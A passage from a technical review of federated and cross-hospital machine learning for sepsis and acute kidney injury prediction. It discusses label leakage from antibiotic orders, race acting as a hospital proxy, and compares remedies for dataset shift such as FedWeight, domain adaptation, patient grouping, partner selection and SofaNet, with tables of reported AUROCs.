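The first two stable features for sepsis are piperacillin and vancomycin, antibiotics that doctors often start together when they suspect a serious infection. Their link to sepsis unsurprisingly holds across hospitals, because doctors everywhere treat suspected infection with antibiotics. These features may therefore add nothing to what the doctor already knows, even though they are stable.

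Pan and colleagues' method of dating sepsis makes this more of a concern. They set onset at the suspected infection or the rise in SOFA score, whichever came earlier, and gave the model data up to six hours before that. If they had dated suspicion by the antibiotic order or an earlier culture, the order marking the infection could not have fallen inside the observation window. But in eICU they had to rely on documented diagnoses, which staff may enter long after the first antibiotic dose.

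Suppose a doctor orders both antibiotics at hour 10 and records the infection at hour 20, and the SOFA score rises at hour 22. Onset is hour 20, so the model receives data up to hour 14, including both drug orders. Its prediction counts as six hours' warning, even though the doctor started treating the condition at hour 10.

This may be common. *Sepsis prediction models are trained on labels that diverge from clinician-recommended treatment* describes a survey of 153 clinicians at three medical centres, who read vignettes based on eight real cases of sepsis. On average, they would have started antibiotics 7.0 hours before the Sepsis-3 onset (95% confidence interval 5.3 to 8.8), which is an hour before Pan's observation window closes.

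The Epic Sepsis Model has the same weakness. Its AUROC at Michigan fell to 0.47 when Kamran and colleagues counted only predictions made before any sign that staff suspected sepsis. In University of Michigan's *Widely used AI tool for early sepsis detection* (2024), Jenna Wiens, one of the researchers, says they suspect some of the model's data "encodes, perhaps unintentionally, clinician suspicion". Epic disputes the practical conclusion, and its spokesperson pointed to other organisations that had published benefits for patients, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *Epic's AI sepsis model faces hurdles, study finds*.

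Laboratory tests and vital signs alone gave a macro AUROC of 0.735, so Pan's model doesn't depend only on antibiotics. Doctors order laboratory tests for a reason, as they do antibiotics, but a blood pressure reading gives information about the patient that a prescription may not. Scoring the model only on patients who had not yet received antibiotics would show how much early warning it gives.

### Race as a stable feature

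Black race is also on the stable list for sepsis. Pan and colleagues cite earlier studies that support body mass index, haematocrit, sodium and blood pressure as risk factors, but they don't discuss race.

One possible non-biological explanation is that the shared network used race as a rough guide to which hospital a patient was in. Black patients make up 53% of the sepsis cohort at hospital 7, which has the lowest sepsis rate, and 4% at hospital 6, which has the highest. Even if race had no link to sepsis within any hospital, 2.9% of Black patients in the combined cohort would have sepsis, compared with 4.6% of other patients, purely because of where they were treated. The shared network doesn't receive the hospital as an input, and the stability loss tests it without the local networks, so using race in this way could reduce its error.

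In Rajendran's results, Black race was among the 100 most important features in the pooled logistic regression for AKI, but not in any hospital's own model. A feature that matters only after pooling may well be helping the model tell the hospitals apart.

If so, a Black patient and a white patient with identical measurements would get different risk scores because of differences between hospitals, some of which come from how staff record infections. The label could also be biased within a hospital. If staff document infection less often in Black patients, a model will assign these patients lower risk, and its alerts for them will come later or not at all. If that happened at all seven hospitals, race would pass a stability test. Removing race from the inputs may not help much, because other features can partly stand in for it.

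Researchers can look for such problems by comparing missed cases and calibration between groups within each hospital. Tertulino and colleagues took a first step with their mortality models, reporting that SCAFFOLD's AUROC on eICU ranged from 0.800 to 0.846 across racial and ethnic groups. Pan and colleagues report no results by group in the main article.

### Replications and extensions

No independent replication of the method on sepsis or AKI seems to have appeared by December 2026, although the code and data are public. The newer federated studies of sepsis, such as Düsing and Cimiano's, address other questions. The closest result on personalisation comes from Tertulino's models for predicting death, where an extra round of local training added at most 0.002 at 49 hospitals. Pan's gains over pooling were larger (0.014 for AKI and 0.031 for sepsis), but the two studies differ in outcomes,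 features and methods.

The most similar study is *FedCARE* (2026), which also divides the features between a shared network and local ones. In one experiment, it uses 101,766 records from 130 US hospitals and gives participants different tasks, such as predicting readmission or length of stay. All participants have 20 features in common, and each has eight or nine more for its own task. *FedCARE* fixes this division in advance according to which participants hold which features, so the experiment doesn't test whether a model can learn which relationships are stable.

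In *FedCARE*, each local network receives the shared network's output together with the private features, whereas Pan's model only adds the two outputs at the end. A *FedCARE* network could therefore learn that a drug indicates higher risk mainly in patients who already have high creatinine. Pan's model can't learn this when creatinine is a stable feature and the drug is a domain-specific one.

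## Other remedies and how they compare

Feature separation deals with drift by giving each hospital some parameters of its own. Other methods change how much each patient counts in training, adapt a trained model to one hospital, or limit which patients or hospitals contribute to the same model. Researchers have tested some of these on sepsis and others only on outcomes such as in-hospital death.

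### Reweighting patients

A hospital that wants a model for its own patients can learn most from similar patients elsewhere. Zhu, Bai and colleagues (2025), in *FedWeight*, built a federated method on this idea. One hospital is the target and the others are sources:

1. Every hospital trains a density estimator, a neural network that estimates how common a given combination of features is among its patients.
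2. The target sends its density estimator to the sources.
3. Each source gives every patient a weight, φ(x) = (p_target(x) / p_source(x))^λ, and trains its copy of the prediction model with these weights.
4. The target averages the copies by hospital size and sends the result back for the next round.

The setting λ controls the strength of the reweighting, and λ = 0 gives ordinary FedAvg.

Suppose 60% of patients at the target are emergency admissions, compared with 20% at a source. With λ = 1, each emergency patient at the source gets a weight of 0.6/0.2 = 3, and every other patient gets 0.4/0.8 = 0.5. Out of 1,000 source patients, the 200 emergency admissions then count as 600 and the other 800 count as 400, which reproduces the target's mix. But the unequal weights reduce precision, so the 1,000 patients carry only about as much information as 500 with equal weights. With λ = 0.5, the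 weights are 1.73 and 0.71. Emergency admissions then make up only 38% of the weighted total, but the sample carries about as much information as 830 equally weighted patients.

Zhu and colleagues assume that hospitals differ only by covariate shift. Reweighting can't correct conditional shift, because the weights depend only on the features. In the earlier furosemide example, reweighting hospital A's patients to resemble B's could change how much the furosemide patients count, but they would all get the same weight, so their AKI risk would still be 16%, not B's 34%.

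Even under covariate shift, reweighting helps mainly when the model, like the earlier one with a single temperature coefficient, is too simple to fit every kind of patient.

*More Generalizable Models For Sepsis Detection Under Covariate Shift* (2021) tested reweighting on sepsis without federated training, using vital signs such as heart rate and temperature. One of its techniques trains a classifier to tell the two groups of patients apart and converts its output into weights. Given equal numbers of patients from each hospital in the example above, the classifier would give an emergency patient a 75% chance of coming from the target, so the weight would be 0.75/0.25, which is again 3. This technique requires both hospitals' records in one place, which is why FedWeight exchanges density estimators instead.

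### FedWeight on sepsis

Zhu and colleagues used the ten eICU hospitals with the most patients. They made five of these hospitals the target in turn, with the other nine as sources each time. The model used drugs, laboratory tests and demographics from one 12-hour interval to predict sepsis in the next, over the first 72 hours in intensive care.

They scored it by the area under the precision-recall curve (AUPRC), which summarises the share of alarms that are correct as the model catches more cases. Random guessing scores about the share of cases that are positive, so AUPRCs from hospitals with different sepsis rates are not comparable.

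For sepsis, FedWeight did significantly better than both FedAvg and FedProx, and two of its three density estimators gave the best results at all five hospitals. When models trained on eICU were tested on MIMIC-III, two of the three versions of FedWeight still beat FedAvg on sepsis. FedProx had a slightly higher average score than FedWeight in this test, but FedWeight's scores varied less.

The significance tests are less convincing than they look. The researchers resampled each test set 100 times and seem to have compared the resulting scores as if they were independent results. With enough resampling, almost any consistent gap would become significant, even with no new patients. FedWeight's gain was also small in their simulation (an average AUPRC of 0.923, against 0.917 for FedAvg), although it should have done well there because patients with the same features had the same risk at every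 site.

FedWeight fits the model without using the target hospital's outcomes, so it would suit a hospital that has not yet labelled its patients. In the experiments, however, the researchers used labels from half of the target's patients to choose settings and decide when to stop training.

The density estimators may also react to differences that have no medical meaning. If 50% of the source's patients receive lispro but only 5% of the target's do, because the target's pharmacy stocks aspart, then lispro patients at the source get a tenth of the normal weight. The effects of such differences multiply across many drugs, so a few patients could end up with very large weights.

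Zhu and colleagues removed much of the apparent drift before any special training began by cleaning the drug names. Hospitals had recorded the same drug as "aspirin", "acetylsalicylic acid" or "aspirin 10mg", so their drug lists barely overlapped. The researchers filled in missing names from drug codes and matched the rest to a list of 237 common drugs, after which the hospitals had over 90% of drugs in common. Patients from different hospitals also mixed much better on a map of drug use. The matching can mislabel drugs, because a drug with no direct match gets the most similar name on the list, even if that name belongs to a different drug.

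The most important drug features in the sepsis model were vancomycin, piperacillin and two other antimicrobials, so its warnings, like those of Pan's model, may partly reflect what doctors already suspected.

### Adapting a model to one hospital

A hospital with some labelled patients can adapt a model to them directly. Tranchellini and colleagues compared ways of doing this for sepsis on 216,536 stays in HiRID, MIMIC-IV and eICU:

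- **Direct use** applies the source's model unchanged.
- **Fine-tuning** updates only the last layers of the source's model on the target's patients.
- **Retraining** starts from the source's model and updates all its parameters on the target's patients.
- **Domain adaptation** trains on both hospitals' labelled patients and pushes the network to represent the two groups alike.
- **Merged training** simply combines the two sets of records.
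- **Local training** uses only the target's patients.

For domain adaptation, the loss is

L = L_source + L_target + λ × L_align

where the first two terms measure prediction error at each hospital. L_align compares the intermediate values that the network calculates for each patient. One version, MMD, penalises differences in how these values are distributed, and the other, CORAL, penalises differences in how they vary together.

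The table gives AUROCs for a convolutional network, the model type that generally did best. The last four columns show results for local models trained on part or all of the target's training data.

| Target | Direct use | Local, 5% | Local, 10% | Local, 20% | Local, all |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HiRID | 0.676 from MIMIC-IV, 0.689 from eICU | 0.567 | 0.679 | 0.675 | 0.748 |
| MIMIC-IV | 0.665 from HiRID | 0.523 | 0.686 | 0.718 | 0.750 |
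| eICU | 0.610 from HiRID | 0.624 | 0.630 | 0.617 | 0.702 |

An imported model was clearly better than a local one only when the hospital had very little data. About 2,400 stays at the Swiss hospital, or 5,100 in Boston, were enough for a local model to do roughly as well or better. (The researchers did not test transfer between MIMIC-IV and eICU, because they could not rule out an overlap between the two American databases.)

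In a preprint by Tranchellini and colleagues, fine-tuning did worse than retraining, domain adaptation and merged training at every size of target data. With fewer than 8,000 target stays, retraining did best, followed by merged training. Between 8,000 and 32,000 stays, domain adaptation had the highest average AUROC (0.720), followed by retraining (0.719) and merged training (0.712). With more than 32,000 stays, merged training had the highest AUROC.

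That lead was not statistically significant. The gap between domain adaptation and merged training had a p-value of 0.02 before correction for multiple comparisons and 0.07 after it, and domain adaptation's lead over retraining was not significant. Retraining is also much easier to arrange, because the target needs only the source's model. In this study, domain adaptation and merged training both needed the source's patient records, so neither was federated. All seven of Pan's hospitals would fall in the group with fewer than 8,000 stays, where retraining did best.

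Domain adaptation could also go wrong when hospitals label very different shares of patients as septic. If the network made two hospitals' patients look exactly alike, it would predict the same average risk at both. That hardly matters in this study, because sepsis rates ranged only from 4.6% to 6.3%. It would matter much more among Pan's hospitals, whose rates vary far more. Retraining avoids this problem because it can learn a new relationship between features and outcome from the target hospital's labels, but it will also learn that hospital's recording habits.

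### Is fine-tuning really a poor choice?

Other studies of intensive care data report better results for fine-tuning. *PULSE-ICU* (2025) describes a large model trained on MIMIC-IV. Without adaptation, the model had an average AUROC of about 0.65 on other datasets. After fine-tuning on 30% of a new dataset, it outperformed models trained from scratch on the whole dataset, except on eICU. eICU is probably an exception because it is large, which leaves less to gain from earlier training. *Towards Foundation Models for Critical Care Time Series* (2024) also reports that fine-tuning helped on unseen datasets, particularly small and medium-sized ones.

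These results may not conflict with Tranchellini's. Many researchers use "fine-tuning" for any further training, including updates to every parameter, which Tranchellini and colleagues call retraining. Their fine-tuning leaves the early layers unchanged, so it can adjust little if the target hospital's laboratory reports a test on a different scale. The other two studies also compared fine-tuning mainly with training from scratch, which is easier to outperform than retraining or merged training.

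### Grouping patients

A hospital may be the wrong unit for personalisation, since each one treats many kinds of patient. In *An Iterative Self-Learning Framework for Medical Domain Generalization*, Wu, Yao and colleagues (2023) give the example of fever, which is expected in a viral infection but a bad sign in a patient with heart disease. Their method, SLDG, automatically sorts patients into groups and fits a separate classifier to each.

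SLDG summarizes each patient's record separately for each type of information, such as diagnoses, treatments and medications. It clusters patients within each type, repeating the clustering during training as the summaries improve, and uses one classifier per group. Four types with five groups each need 20 classifiers, whereas one for every combination of groups would need 5⁴ = 625. For a new patient, SLDG gives more weight to the classifiers of the closest groups and averages the predictions over the types.

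The researchers trained on eICU hospitals in three US regions and tested on those in the Midwest, which they chose because it had shown the largest drop in a pilot study. They predicted readmission within 15 days and death, but not sepsis or AKI.

| Training | AUROC, readmission | AUROC, death |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, other three regions | 0.510 | 0.803 |
| IRM | 0.538 | 0.811 |
| Best alternative (MMLD) | 0.578 | 0.818 |
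| SLDG | 0.623 | 0.824 |
| Trained on the Midwest | 0.677 | 0.839 |

For both death and readmission, SLDG recovered more than half of the gap between ordinary training and training on the Midwest. This is a better result than Rockenschaub and colleagues got from the five methods they tested for AKI and sepsis. But most of the improvement was in readmission, where the ordinary model was barely better than chance. For death, SLDG beat the best alternative by only 0.006.

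SLDG can handle conditional shift that comes from a different mix of patients. In the furosemide example, separate classifiers for heart failure and kidney failure could work at both hospitals. They wouldn't help if the hospitals documented sepsis differently in the same kind of patient. The method also isn't federated, because it clusters all the training patients together.

### Choosing partner hospitals

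A hospital can also train only with partners whose data help. *Client-Centered Federated Learning for Heterogeneous EHRs* (2024) averages each hospital's patient representations and picks partners with similar averages. It reports that a hospital could train with fewer partners this way without losing performance. It also feeds records to the model as text, so hospitals don't need to convert their codes to a common standard.

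Like Song and colleagues' distance measure, this kind of selection could miss conditional shift. *Adaptive Bayesian Partner Selection for Federated Clinical Centers* (Seidi, Roy and Das, 2026) instead measures whether a partner's model improves the hospital's own predictions. Each hospital keeps a running estimate of every other hospital's usefulness, from 0 to 1, where 0.5 means no effect. After training with a partner, it checks the change in AUROC on its own held-out patients. A drop of 0.1 or more counts as 0, and a gain of 0.1 or more counts as 1. Changes in between are scaled linearly, so a gain of 0.02 counts as 0.6 and moves the estimate slightly upwards.

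Hospitals then propose training together to the most promising partners, giving extra weight to those they have rarely tried. A hospital can refuse a proposal, and one with no willing partner trains alone for that round.

Seidi and colleagues tested this on deaths in hospital, using 230 "centers" that were slices of MIMIC-IV, the Boston hospital's data. Each slice covered one care unit over a two-year window, with about 300 stays on average. MIMIC-IV shifts patients' dates at random, so the windows don't correspond to real years.

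| Training | AUROC | Data sent, relative to FedAvg |
|---|---|---|
| Local | 0.587 | 0 |
| FedAvg | 0.755 | 1 |
| FedDyn, the best standard federated method | 0.758 | 1 |
| Partner selection, full version | 0.758 | 0.09 |
| Pooled | 0.827 | not applicable |

Partner selection reduced communication but did not improve accuracy. The reduction matters little here because the network is well under a megabyte. With the data divided into 40 larger centers of roughly 2,000 stays each, FedAvg reached 0.813 and partner selection reached 0.793.

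Restricting the choice to similar centers didn't help either. In a simpler version of the method, the AUROC was 0.748 without a restriction, 0.742 with partners of similar size and patient mix, and 0.739 with partners with similar death rates. When centers had to look for dissimilar partners, 41% of them did not take part in a typical round, and the AUROC fell to 0.694. However, the centers were all slices of one hospital's data, with the same laboratory and record system. Choosing partners carefully might matter more among hospitals that differ in these ways.

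### Using medical knowledge when patients are few

Ding, Rong and colleagues (2023), in *Cross-center Early Sepsis Recognition by Medical Knowledge Guided Collaborative Learning*, studied the smallest hospitals. They simulated two, one with 1% of the patients in MIMIC-III (about 134, of whom roughly 27 were septic) and the other with 1% of those in a public sepsis competition dataset (about 47, of whom roughly 14 were septic). Pan's hospital 7 was in a similar position.

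The SofaNet network learns to predict sepsis and four organ scores from SOFA (clotting, liver, circulation and kidneys). Every patient has organ scores, including those who never become septic, so the network has far more to learn from. The scores also come from measurements and treatments, so they depend less than the sepsis label on how staff document infections. The two hospitals exchange model parameters and use MMD to align their patients' representations, as in Tranchellini's domain adaptation, but without moving the original records.

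| Training | AUROC, MIMIC-III | AUROC, competition data |
|---|---|---|
| Local boosted trees | 0.911 | 0.759 |
| Local recurrent network | 0.899 | 0.628 |
| Local SofaNet | 0.907 | 0.690 |
| Fine-tuning between hospitals | 0.922 | 0.796 |
| SofaNet with both hospitals | 0.919 | 0.817 |

The hospital with less data gained more. Its AUROC rose from 0.690 to 0.817 when SofaNet trained with the other hospital, but ordinary fine-tuning reached 0.796, so most of the benefit came from training with another hospital. When each hospital trained alone, boosted trees did better than SofaNet at both. The organ scores probably helped a little, but the local SofaNet also differs in structure from the plain recurrent network.

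Ding and colleagues acknowledge that parameters and patient representations can indirectly reveal the original data. The risk seems greater here than with FedAvg, because the hospitals exchange representations of individual patients. With only 47 patients, each one is also easier to identify.

### Side by side

| Remedy | Shift it addresses | Data needed from the target hospital | Information exchanged | Use at a new hospital | Interpretability |
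|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feature separation | Conditional | Labelled patients | Gates and shared network | Shared network alone, or with a new local network | Lists which features are stable |
| FedWeight | Covariate | Unlabelled patients, plus labels for tuning | Density estimators and model parameters | Needs a new density estimator and new training | Shows which patients count most |
| Retraining | Covariate and conditional | Labelled patients | Source's model | Direct use at first, then retraining | Doesn't show what differs |
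| Domain adaptation | Mainly covariate | Labelled patients | Patient records, in Tranchellini's version | Needs new training with source data | Low, because it aligns hidden values |
| SLDG | Conditional, if it comes from patient mix | None | Pooled patient records | Direct use | Groups are open to inspection |
| Partner selection | Either, if it affects AUROC | Labelled patients | Model parameters and summary statistics | Must join and try partners | Shows which hospitals help, but not why |
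| SofaNet | Mainly covariate | A few labelled patients | Parameters and patient representations | Needs joint training | Predicts familiar organ scores |

We can't rank these methods by their published scores. SofaNet scored 0.919 on MIMIC-III after training on fewer than 200 patients, while Tranchellini's best average with 8,000 to 32,000 local stays was 0.720. The difference must come largely from the tasks. Ding and colleagues excluded patients whose values were mostly missing, and 20% of the rest in MIMIC-III were septic, compared with about 5% of the stays in Tranchellini's MIMIC-IV data. Pan and colleagues had a third kind of task, with one prediction per patient.

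Comparing each method's gain over its own baseline is not much more reliable, because a poorly tuned baseline inflates the gain. Zhu and colleagues tuned FedProx separately for each target hospital, which makes their comparison fairer than most. None of these studies tested feature separation, although Zhu and colleagues cite Pan's paper.

Some of the remedies could work together. Tranchellini and colleagues propose setting the strength of adaptation separately for each feature, instead of aligning all features equally, and suggest that merged models could include layers specific to each hospital. A model with both changes would be fairly similar to Pan's.
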